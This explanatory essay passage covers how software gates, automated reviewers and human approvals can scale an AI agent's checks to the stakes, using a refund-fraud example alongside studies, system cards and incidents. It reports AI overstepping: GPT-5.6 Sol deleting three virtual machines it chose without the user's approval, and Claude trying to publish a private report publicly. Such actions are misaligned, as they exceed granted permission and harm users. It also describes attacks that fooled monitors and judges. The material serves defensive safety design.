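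The researchers could also run versions that tell the agent the chance that a claim is false, the loss from a mistake, both or neither. An agent that adjusted its checks only when given both figures would be poor at estimating them, while one that still didn't adjust would be poor at using them. The researchers would need several wordings of each version. They would also need both genuine and fake photographs, to see whether the agent acts on what its checks find. They would need about 390 independent runs at each level of loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking from 50% to 60% of claims.

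## How can software make checks follow the stakes?

Agents may not adjust their checking to the stakes on their own, but a software gate can do it for them. The gate receives every proposed action before the payment system does, so a shop can set its rules there instead of relying on the agent to follow them. The hard part is deciding what to do with a photograph and a request for money.

### Requiring evidence for each premise

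In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang and colleagues describe a gate that ignores anything the model writes about the evidence. The model can propose a refund, but separate programs have to confirm the facts behind it. The researchers call an agent that works this way an *evidence-carrying agent*. Each action goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes the action and its details, such as a $200 refund to a particular customer.
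2. The gate looks up the list of premises for that type of action.
3. Separate programs check the premises and issue certificates for those they can confirm. A certificate records the fact, its source, the program that confirmed it, that program's confidence and whether the source is trusted.
4. The gate allows the action if trusted certificates cover every premise. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. If the evidence contradicts a premise, or the gate can't establish where required evidence came from, it blocks the action.

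Zhang and colleagues wrote lists for clicking, typing, opening web addresses, sending messages and extracting data. A shop would have to write its own list for refunds. For the cracked vase, the list might include checking that the customer bought the vase, that nobody has already refunded it and that it arrived broken.

The order database can certify the first premise and the payment records can certify the second. The third is harder because an image program can certify that the photograph shows a crack but not when the vase broke, and the photograph comes from the person asking for money. If the refund is a store credit that the shop can cancel, the gate would refer the request to a member of staff. It wouldn't allow an irreversible bank transfer without trusted evidence, such as a courier's report that the parcel arrived crushed.

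This gate would treat a $20 refund and a $5,000 refund the same way, because its rule depends on whether the action is reversible, not on the amount. Designers can set a different confidence threshold for each task, so a shop could demand stronger evidence for larger refunds, though it would have to work out those thresholds itself.

### How often could this gate be wrong?

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often an unsupported claim by the model can turn a refusal or a question into an approval:

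chance of wrongful approval ≤ chance that the list omits a premise + chance that the action bypasses the gate + chance of a false certificate, added up over the unsupported premises

A wrongful approval needs at least one of these failures. The chance that at least one happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related.

Suppose the chances are 1% for an omitted premise, 0.5% for a bypass and 2% for a false certificate. At most 3.5% of false claims would then get through. If 5% of all claims are false and the gate approves every genuine one, at most 0.18% of approved claims would be false. The expected loss on an approved $5,000 claim would be about $9, just under the $10 cost of abstaining in the earlier example. On a $10,000 claim it would be about $18, so the shop should abstain or find a better check.

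The first of these chances is probably the hardest to estimate. If a list omits a premise, a fraudster who finds the gap can use it on every claim.

### What the evidence gate stopped

The certificates in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from programs that read a page's code, visible text and accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. When the researchers attacked these programs directly, 15% of the first 1,500 attempts got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.22%. But those 1,700 attempts were 100 versions of each of 17 attacks, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

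Four of the 17 attacks still fooled the program that read the accessibility tree every time. The gate stopped them because it rejects a premise if any channel marks the source as untrusted.

The researchers also ran complete tasks, some harmless and some unsafe:

| Test | Harmless tasks allowed | Unsafe tasks | Unsafe actions executed | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 constructed tasks | 60 of 60 | 140 | 0 | 2.67% |
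| 120 tasks in a live browser | 30 of 35 | 85 | 0 | 4.3% |

The upper limits depend on the number of unsafe tasks, which is smaller than the total. Even with no failures in 85 tasks, one in 23 unsafe actions could be getting through.

Much of the protection came from comparing channels. When the gate checked only one channel, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through, although Zhang and colleagues don't break that figure down. In a separate test, an attack that fooled two unprotected channels at once succeeded all 100 times. As with image detectors, a second check helps little if the same trick defeats both.

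The 0% results don't carry over to customers' damage photographs, because there is no page code or accessibility tree to compare them with. A shop would need other channels, such as courier records, to get similar protection.

Zhang and colleagues do have good evidence for ignoring the model's own account. They replayed 7,488 recorded tasks through the gate, and when the model could issue its own certificates, every unsafe action got through. Asking another model to judge the actions also worked badly, with five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge allowing 79% to 99% of unsafe actions. The result depended on the tasks, though. A GPT-5.4 judge modelled on an existing defence allowed none of 40 standard unsafe actions, but 7 of 30 designed to fool it.

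### Buying the most useful check

AMV-Guard, the gate that Wang and colleagues built on the theory described earlier, puts a price on mistakes. Only consequential actions reach it, and each one goes through these steps:

1. A language model and a set of fixed rules each propose premises. The gate keeps a proposal from the model only if it refers to a stored memory, an available check or the target of the action.
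2. A statistical model estimates how likely each stored memory is to be wrong, based on its age, its source and whether anything contradicts it. The agent's own confidence is only one of the inputs.
3. The gate assigns a loss to each kind of failure, such as sending a message to the wrong person or breaking a policy. If two false premises would cause the same failure, it counts the loss once.
4. The gate calculates the value of each check and runs the one worth most after its price. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a useful pair.
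5. It updates its estimates after each result and repeats the calculation until no check is worth running. Then it acts or abstains.

If a required premise is at least 95% likely to be false, the gate sends the evidence back to the agent, which can propose a different action.

In the earlier refund example with two $1 checks, the gate would pay a $20 claim immediately, check a $200 claim once, and pay a $5,000 claim only if it passes both checks. The plan for the $5,000 claim costs about $6.66 on average, compared with $10 for abstaining.

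AMV-Guard also won't act if the expected loss is above a set limit, or if there is more than a 5% chance of a loss above that limit. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the limit was half the cost of abstaining, which would be $5 for the shop. If the shop had only one check, this limit would lower the largest claim worth checking from $1,520 to $860.

### Did pricing the loss help?

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents do tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The evidence was stored memories that might be out of date, not images. The researchers ran each of 640 test cases three times, with different random errors in the checks each time.

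The study measured harm in two ways. *Harmful approvals* assesses the gate itself. It is the share of cases in which the gate allowed a harmful action that the agent had originally proposed, excluding 40 cases where the agent chose the wrong action or misunderstood the request. *Raw harm* covers all 640 cases and counts any executed action that caused a loss above the limit, including those resulting from the agent's planning mistakes.

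| Policy | Harmful approvals | Raw harm | Cases with an allowed action | Average checking cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 68.75% | 100% | 0 | 68.23% |
| Always check | 23.67% | 28.02% | 62.67% | 1.976 | 74.58% |
| Choose checks in advance | 0% | 6.82% | 38.83% | 1.843 | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 7.03% | 44.17% | 1.219 | 73.91% |

AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than the policy that had the same information but chose its checks in advance and didn't change them as results came in. The two were equally safe by AMV-Guard's own measure.

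Raw harm is a more useful measure for a shop, because the shop loses the money whether the gate or the agent made the mistake. By that measure, about one case in 14 still ended in harm. A gate that confirms every premise of a refund can't help much if the agent chose a refund when the customer wanted a replacement.

AMV-Guard allowed an action in only 44.17% of cases because two-thirds of the proposed actions were unsafe. It allowed every safe action, and the other allowed actions came after the agent had revised its plan. In 31.83% of cases, the agent resolved the request without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24% the gate abstained. A shop where 95% of claims are genuine would learn more from a test with mostly safe actions, since its main concern might be how many honest customers the gate delays.

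The comparison with always checking also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing checks better, because the always-check policy usually went ahead after running its checks, without AMV-Guard's final limits on risk. Some of the gap between 23.67% and 0% therefore comes from AMV-Guard's stricter rule for acting on the results.

Spending less on checks sometimes came with worse results. When the agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard spent 58.9% less on checks than the policy that chose them in advance. But it completed 70.16% of tasks instead of 74.79%, and raw harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%.

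The earlier test that changed only the loss had 500 cases at each level. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It approved no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, but it approved them in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases, as often as a version that ignored the loss. A gate that adjusts its checks to the stakes can therefore still allow a lot of harm if the losses it uses are too low to justify more checks.

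The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. Wang and colleagues recalibrated the gate but transferred only the part that decides when to check. Each action had one combined premise and one combined check, so the experiment didn't test finding premises or choosing between checks.

| Policy | Harmful approvals | Safe actions allowed | Tasks completed | Average checking cost |
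|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 18.95% | 100% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Always check | 6.32% | 54.74% | 11.0% | 5.600 |
| Choose checks in advance | 8.42% | 72.63% | 30.5% | 2.655 |
| AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 70.53% | 28.0% | 2.090 |

AMV-Guard again spent 21.3% less on checks than the policy that chose them in advance. Harmful approvals differed by one case out of 190 (15 against 16), and AMV-Guard completed slightly fewer tasks. The policy of always acting completed the most tasks but made more than twice as many harmful approvals.

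### Choosing which pictures to look at

*ActiveEvidence* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for deciding which of many pictures an agent should open, which neither gate does. The agent has a question and a pool of images, 19.5 per case on average. Viewing a preview or the full picture takes computing and time and counts against a limit on requests, but seeing a file's size, dimensions and format does not.

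At each step, the system estimates how much each affordable option would improve the answer and subtracts the option's price. It then requests the option with the highest net benefit, or stops if none seems worthwhile. It can also decline to answer if answering seems too risky.

Some pictures are useful only together. The system estimates this with

extra value of a pair = Q(both) − Q(first) − Q(second) + Q(neither)

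where Q is the quality of the answer with those pictures. Suppose an agent can settle a claim only if it has a photograph of the crack and another of the shipping label. Q is 1 with both pictures and 0 otherwise, so the extra value is 1. If either of two similar photographs of the crack would be enough alone, the extra value is −1, because the second adds nothing.

Calculating this for every pair would take a lot of computing, so the system starts with rough upper and lower limits for each option's score, then refines only the limits that could change its choice. For example, if the leading option scores 0.42 and no other can score above 0.43, a system with a tolerance of 0.02 can stop calculating. The option it picks is guaranteed to score within the tolerance of the best one, but the scores could still be wrong.

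Hu and colleagues tested the system on 128 cases. These are four of the policies they compared:

| Policy | Answer score | Relevant evidence found | Average image requests | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use no images | 0.687 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always request images | 0.817 | 94.8% | 4.93 | 808,600 |
| Best other learned policy | 0.828 | 85.6% | 1.82 | 299,400 |
| ActiveEvidence | 0.842 | 87.3% | 1.74 | 286,500 |

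ActiveEvidence used about a third as many visual tokens (the pieces into which software divides an image for a model) as a policy that always requested images, and its answers were slightly better. The always-request policy found more of the relevant evidence, so its answers may have been worse because irrelevant pictures misled the model that wrote them. With the shortcut, the system calculated 19.6 interactions per decision instead of 191.4 and chose the same option as the full calculation 99.2% of the time.

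The lead over the best other learned policy was small, and the test cases came from only four subject areas. The system must also handle 580 to 1,290 questions before its savings offset the computing used to train it, so it would suit a busy shop better than a small one.

ActiveEvidence weighs answer quality against the effort of looking, without accounting for what happens after the answer, so it would examine the same pictures for a $20 refund as for a $5,000 one. A designer could make it follow the stakes by replacing answer quality with the loss that a better decision would avoid. The system would still need a separate check on whether the pictures were genuine.

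### What people still have to supply

A gate can check only the premises on its list. A shop might remember to check its own payment records before giving a refund but forget that the customer could already have got the money back through a card company.

Language models can help write these lists but still miss some premises. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the premises for 12 more tools, for which experts had identified 50 in total. It found 46% of them by a strict count and 88% by a looser count that grouped similar premises. Testing the lists with simulated attacks raised the looser figure to 96%. An expert then found the rest in less than a minute per tool.

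A check that misses even a few critical premises can let through many harmful actions. With familiar tools, AMV-Guard found every critical premise and approved no harmful actions. In unfamiliar subject areas, it found 92.45% of critical premises, and harmful approvals rose to 15.19%.

Someone also has to supply figures for the loss each mistake would cause. AMV-Guard learned most of its figures from training cases in a simulator, which had a record of what each mistake did, but a shop may have no such record.

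Mistakes in these figures can greatly increase harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated a gate that weighs the chance of an error, the loss and whether the action is reversible. When they halved its loss estimates, the share of tasks with severe harm rose from 7.0% to 18.8%. A gate that ranked actions only by the chance of error did worse, at 25.9% under the same conditions. In the refund example, a shop that recorded only half of its losses would pay claims of up to about $107 without a check, instead of $53.

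The reliability of the checks matters just as much. Halving it in the CASEL simulation raised severe harm to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the reliability of each simulated check, but a shop has to measure this itself.

### Fixed tiers or a computed price?

Many gates avoid these calculations by sorting actions into fixed tiers. For example, reading an order might need no approval, while a bank transfer always does. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes based on how fully someone can undo an action. The strictest class includes any tool the gate doesn't recognise and anything sent to outsiders, since deleting a message doesn't make people forget it.

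Fixed tiers don't need an estimate of how likely a photograph is to be false, so a persuasive message can't loosen the checks by making the risk seem lower. Staff can read the rules in advance, and the same request always gets the same treatment.

But people may disagree about which tier an action belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could undo it. This wasn't an independent review, so it doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate.

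Tiers can also be too broad. A $20 refund and a $5,000 refund use the same tool and may be equally hard to reverse, so a system that sorts actions only by type would treat them alike. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of how serious the harm would be.

Rules based on the details of an action can help match checks to the stakes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts actions into four tiers and can put a narrow search in a lower tier than a bulk export, even when both use the same tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates some actions as more severe if they involve people outside the organisation. A shop could similarly rate refunds by amount. However, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that very fine categories are hard to maintain, while coarse ones block safe actions.

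The *CASEL* simulation compares a computed price with simpler rules, each with the same computing budget. Tasks had 20 steps. Depending on the action, the gate could run a check, try the action in a safe copy of the system or ask a person:

| How the gate chose which actions to examine | Tasks with severe harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Size of the loss | 4.38% | 13.8% |
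| Chance of error × loss | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| Full calculation, including the price of each option | 7.02% | 8.7% |

Ranking by loss alone, which is closest to a system of fixed tiers, led to the fewest tasks with severe harm. It also sent the most actions to a person for approval, while the full calculation needed 37% fewer approvals. The simulation assumed that a person's approval would remove 96% of errors, so the advantage of ranking by loss could shrink if people catch fewer.

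A shop can combine the two approaches by calculating the limits in advance and writing them down as tiers. In the earlier example with a single check, the calculated limits were $53 and $1,520. Rounding them to $50 and $1,500 would add at most about 15 cents to the expected cost of any claim.

Out-of-date tiers are much more expensive. If the share of false photographs rose from 5% to 14%, the shop should stop relying on that check for claims above $491. If it kept the old tiers, a $1,000 claim would cost $17.12 on average, versus $10 for abstaining. The shop should therefore recalculate its tiers whenever its estimates of fraud or check accuracy change. A computed price adjusts sooner only if someone keeps those same estimates up to date.

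For refunds, amount-based tiers are probably the better place to start, because a shop can explain them to staff and test them on past claims. Calculating a price for each action makes more sense when an agent has many checks to choose from and the shop has enough records of past mistakes to estimate losses.

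## When should a person decide, and when is it better to make the action undoable?

A person's decision is one more check that costs money, takes time and is sometimes wrong, so it is worth having only if it could change what the agent does. A shop can also reduce its losses by making mistakes easier to undo, for example by holding each refund for two days before sending it.

### What is a person's approval worth?

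Suppose, as before, that 5% of photographs are false and each refusal costs the shop $10. A reviewer who stops a false $200 claim then saves the shop $190. If reviewers never refuse a genuine claim, each review is worth $8.55 when they stop 90% of false claims and $1.29 when they stop 13.6%. At $24 an hour, $1.29 pays for about three minutes of a reviewer's time.

The 13.6% comes from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, while an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

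The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as they handled more requests, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a 5% refusal rate, a review of the $200 claim would be worth 48 cents.

Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would hardly have helped. They caught only six commands that it let through, so the two together would have blocked 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%.

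Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Judging a photograph also differs from judging a command. A shop could run the same kind of test by slipping a few known fakes into its reviewers' queue.

### How often do people say yes?

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. If 95% of a shop's claims are genuine, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of them. The experiment is better evidence, because every tester saw a command that deserved a refusal.

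Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may often just want a different plan, but they seem to read plans more closely than single commands. A shop might therefore do better to have staff review a customer's whole case once instead of approving each step.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% have either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about typed commands. Its February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising, but in a different way. This works well for a file that someone can restore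 but badly for a bank transfer, because the money may be gone by the time anyone objects.

The same study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

If about 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as the study estimates, a person who approved only those would see about one call in 125. An agent that makes 250 calls a day would need approval for about two of them. A refund agent would probably need it more often, because payments make up more of its work.

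In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code users. The reviewer blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of the chats that use it.

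Automated reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

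### Does the agent ask before it acts?

Approval can only help if the agent asks for it. OpenAI trains its agents to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and tests how reliably they do so:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Wider set of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

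The first row comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which notes that flaws in the test make 91% an underestimate. The second comes from the GPT-5.6 system card. Both models asked more reliably before payments and important messages than before other actions, so they adjusted to the type of action. The tests don't show whether they would treat a $20 payment differently from a $5,000 one.

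These scores measure whether the agent asks, not whether the person answers correctly. If an agent asks before 98% of payments and its user catches 13.6% of the bad ones it asks about, asking stops about 13% of bad payments. Asking before every payment would raise that only to 13.6%.

A user may do much better on their own purchases, because they know what they meant to buy. They can easily spot the wrong size of shoe, but may have no way of knowing that the shop is fake. A shop employee who sees only the customer's photograph knows little more than the agent does, so they help more by calling the courier.

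ChatGPT agent also had a stricter form of supervision at launch. When it used a browser in a sensitive place, such as a bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This lets the user step in, but takes up time the agent was supposed to save.

An approval also has to cover the action the agent takes. OpenAI describes a case where a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without checking with the user, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. It later reported that some unsaved work may have been lost. A payment system can prevent this kind of substitution by tying each approval to one customer, one order and one amount, and cancelling the approval if any of them changes.

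### What the reviewer has to see

Suppose a refund agent receives a customer's photograph of a broken vase and sends its manager the message "Damage confirmed, $200 refund, approve?" If the agent would write the same message whether or not the photograph was genuine, the manager can't tell from the message whether it is. The manager's approval then adds no evidence that the vase was damaged, however carefully the manager reads the message.

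Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the results of the agent's tools because they could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went too far.

This design is better suited to judging what the user wanted than to checking whether a fact is true. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Similarly, a reviewer who saw only "refund $200 to this customer" couldn't tell whether the vase was really broken.

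A person deciding on the refund should therefore see the original photograph, who sent it and when, the order and payment records, and the result of each check. The reviewer should also see whether the shop can get the money back and any doubts raised along the way, such as the warehouse clerk's "hard to tell" in the earlier example. The agent's explanation can come after the reviewer has formed a view.

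### The alert that reviewers had already cancelled

In October 2025, an AI system that searches school camera images for weapons mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. Police officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, then pointed guns at the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, and handcuffed him outside Kenwood High School. Tsui and Sottile report for CNN, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, that security staff had already cancelled the alert when the principal passed it on.

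People had reviewed the image twice by then. A team at Omnilert, the company behind the system, thought that it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district, together with a short video, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district's safety staff decided that there was no weapon. The school system later gave the newspaper this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
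| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to a school police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The second review was quick and correct, but it didn't stop the police response. The principal had received the alert but didn't know about the cancellation, and the police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. A shop could make the same mistake if a reviewer rejected a refund in one system while the payment stayed in another system's queue. The rejection has to cancel the payment, and anyone who received the original request should also receive the rejection.

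Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same technology but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, said the county had had no false positives. Baltimore County has many more students, so the difference in results may not come from the procedure. The Baltimore Banner reported that, after the incident, Baltimore County told principals to take any concerns about an alert to the district's safety or schools directors.

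### Stopping the trains while staff look

In December 2025, a picture on social media appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, England. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake had just shaken the area, which made the picture more believable. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. They found no damage, but 32 passenger and freight services were delayed.

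The picture was probably made with AI, but CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that nobody has verified its origin. To decide what to do, Network Rail needed to know whether the bridge was safe, not where the picture came from. An inspection could establish that even if nothing in the picture looked fake.

The transport minister Lord Hendy (2025) told Parliament in *Railways* that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. In such cases, it slows or stops trains and sends staff to inspect, while checking the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors.

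Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the trains costs £100,000 and that a train crossing a broken bridge would cause £50 million of harm. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 0.2%, so Network Rail could be almost certain that a picture was fake and still be right to stop the trains.

The precaution took time from passengers that nobody can give back. It also gives a hoaxer an easy way to disrupt the railway. Faster checks would help more than ignoring pictures would. If a camera could show within ten minutes that the bridge was standing, each hoax would do much less damage, although an inspection might still be necessary after a stronger earthquake.

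### Ways to make a mistake cost less

A shop can use the same approach, because an agent doesn't have to choose between paying a claim in full and refusing it:

| Method | How it works for a refund | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent prepares the refund and an employee sends it | The employee sends it without reading it |
| Hold | The agent approves the refund, but the money leaves two days later | Nobody looks for new evidence in the meantime |
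| Delayed payment | The shop pays once the courier has collected the item | The parcel may contain something else |
| Spending limit | The payment system stops the agent at $500 a day | Small losses add up, and honest customers may have to wait |
| Backup | The software copies a customer's record before the agent changes it | The copy can't bring back money or messages |
| Partial action | The agent refunds $50 now and the rest after an inspection | A cheat may be happy with $50 |

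Unlike every check described so far, a spending limit doesn't require the shop to know how many photographs are false or how well its detector works, because the agent can't lose more than $500 a day. The limit has to be in the payment system, so that the agent can't exceed it even if it follows a planted instruction.

Coding agents already rely on backups to avoid unnecessary approvals. Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't examine edits to files inside the user's project, because version control, which records changes to code, lets people review them later. Recent work may not be recorded yet, so Anthropic now shows the reviewer whether there are unrecorded changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

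### How a 48-hour hold changes the refund example

In the earlier example, 5% of photographs are false, a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, and each refusal costs $10. Now suppose the agent can approve a refund and have the payment system wait 48 hours before sending the money. During that time, the courier's delivery report arrives and the shop compares the photograph with other new claims.

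Suppose this exposes 80% of false claims, whether or not their photographs would pass the check, and never flags a genuine one. The wait costs 50 cents per claim in lost goodwill, and cancelling a false claim costs $10, the same as any other refusal.

If the agent holds every claim without checking the photograph, the cost per claim has three parts:

- 50 cents for the wait
- 40 cents for cancelling the 4% of claims that the shop exposes as false
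- 1% of the refund, for the false claims that still get through

On a $200 claim, the hold costs $2.90. Checking the photograph and paying at once if it passes costs $3.40, so the hold is better.

The agent could also do both, by checking every photograph and holding the claims that pass. This costs $2.87 plus 0.1% of the refund, or $3.07 on a $200 claim. The check alone reduced the expected cost of this claim from $10 to $3.40, but adding it to the hold raises the cost by 17 cents, so it is no longer worthwhile.

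For larger claims, the agent should use both:

| Refund | Pay at once | Check, then pay | Hold, then pay | Check, hold, then pay | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10.00 | $3.40 | $2.90 | $3.07 | $10.00 |
| $1,000 | $50.00 | $7.40 | $10.90 | $3.87 | $10.00 |
| $5,000 | $250.00 | $27.40 | $50.90 | $7.87 | $10.00 |

With these figures, the agent should pay claims below about $23 at once, hold claims from there up to about $219 without checking them, check and hold claims up to about $7,130, and abstain above that. A hold can therefore make a check unnecessary on a medium-sized claim and worthwhile on a large one. With a single check and no hold, the agent had to abstain on the $5,000 claim.

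The result depends on what the shop learns during the two days. On the $200 claim, holding beats checking only if the wait exposes at least 75% of false claims. If nobody looks at anything, the shop spends 50 cents on the wait and still loses an average of $10. Fraudsters could also adapt by making claims that a delivery report can't contradict, such as a cracked item in an undamaged box.

### When waiting or undoing doesn't work

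A message can't be undone once a stranger has read it. The "undo" option in email programs usually just delays sending for a few seconds, so it can't recall a message that has already gone out. A leaked file is even harder to take back, because anyone who has it can copy it.

Some actions, such as publishing private data, have to be checked before the agent takes them. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do. Anthropic now designs the reviewer never to approve sending private data outside, so a user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave the automated mode.

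Waiting can also do harm. If a customer sends a photograph of a broken inhaler, a 48-hour hold on the replacement could put them in danger. The shop should send the inhaler immediately and check the photograph afterwards, since the shop would lose only one inhaler if the claim were false.

In an emergency, the agent should also act first and check afterwards. If a customer sends a picture of a heater on fire, the agent should stop selling that model and alert staff before anyone has examined the picture. If the picture is fake, the shop can put the heater back on sale in an hour.

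Acting first is safest when the first step does little harm if the alarm is false. Pausing a product or stopping a train usually meets this condition, but sending armed police to confront a teenager doesn't. A real gun at a school might leave no time for a long review, so it matters even more that the officers know what the reviewers have found. At Kenwood, the review took about two minutes, and its result was available 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert.
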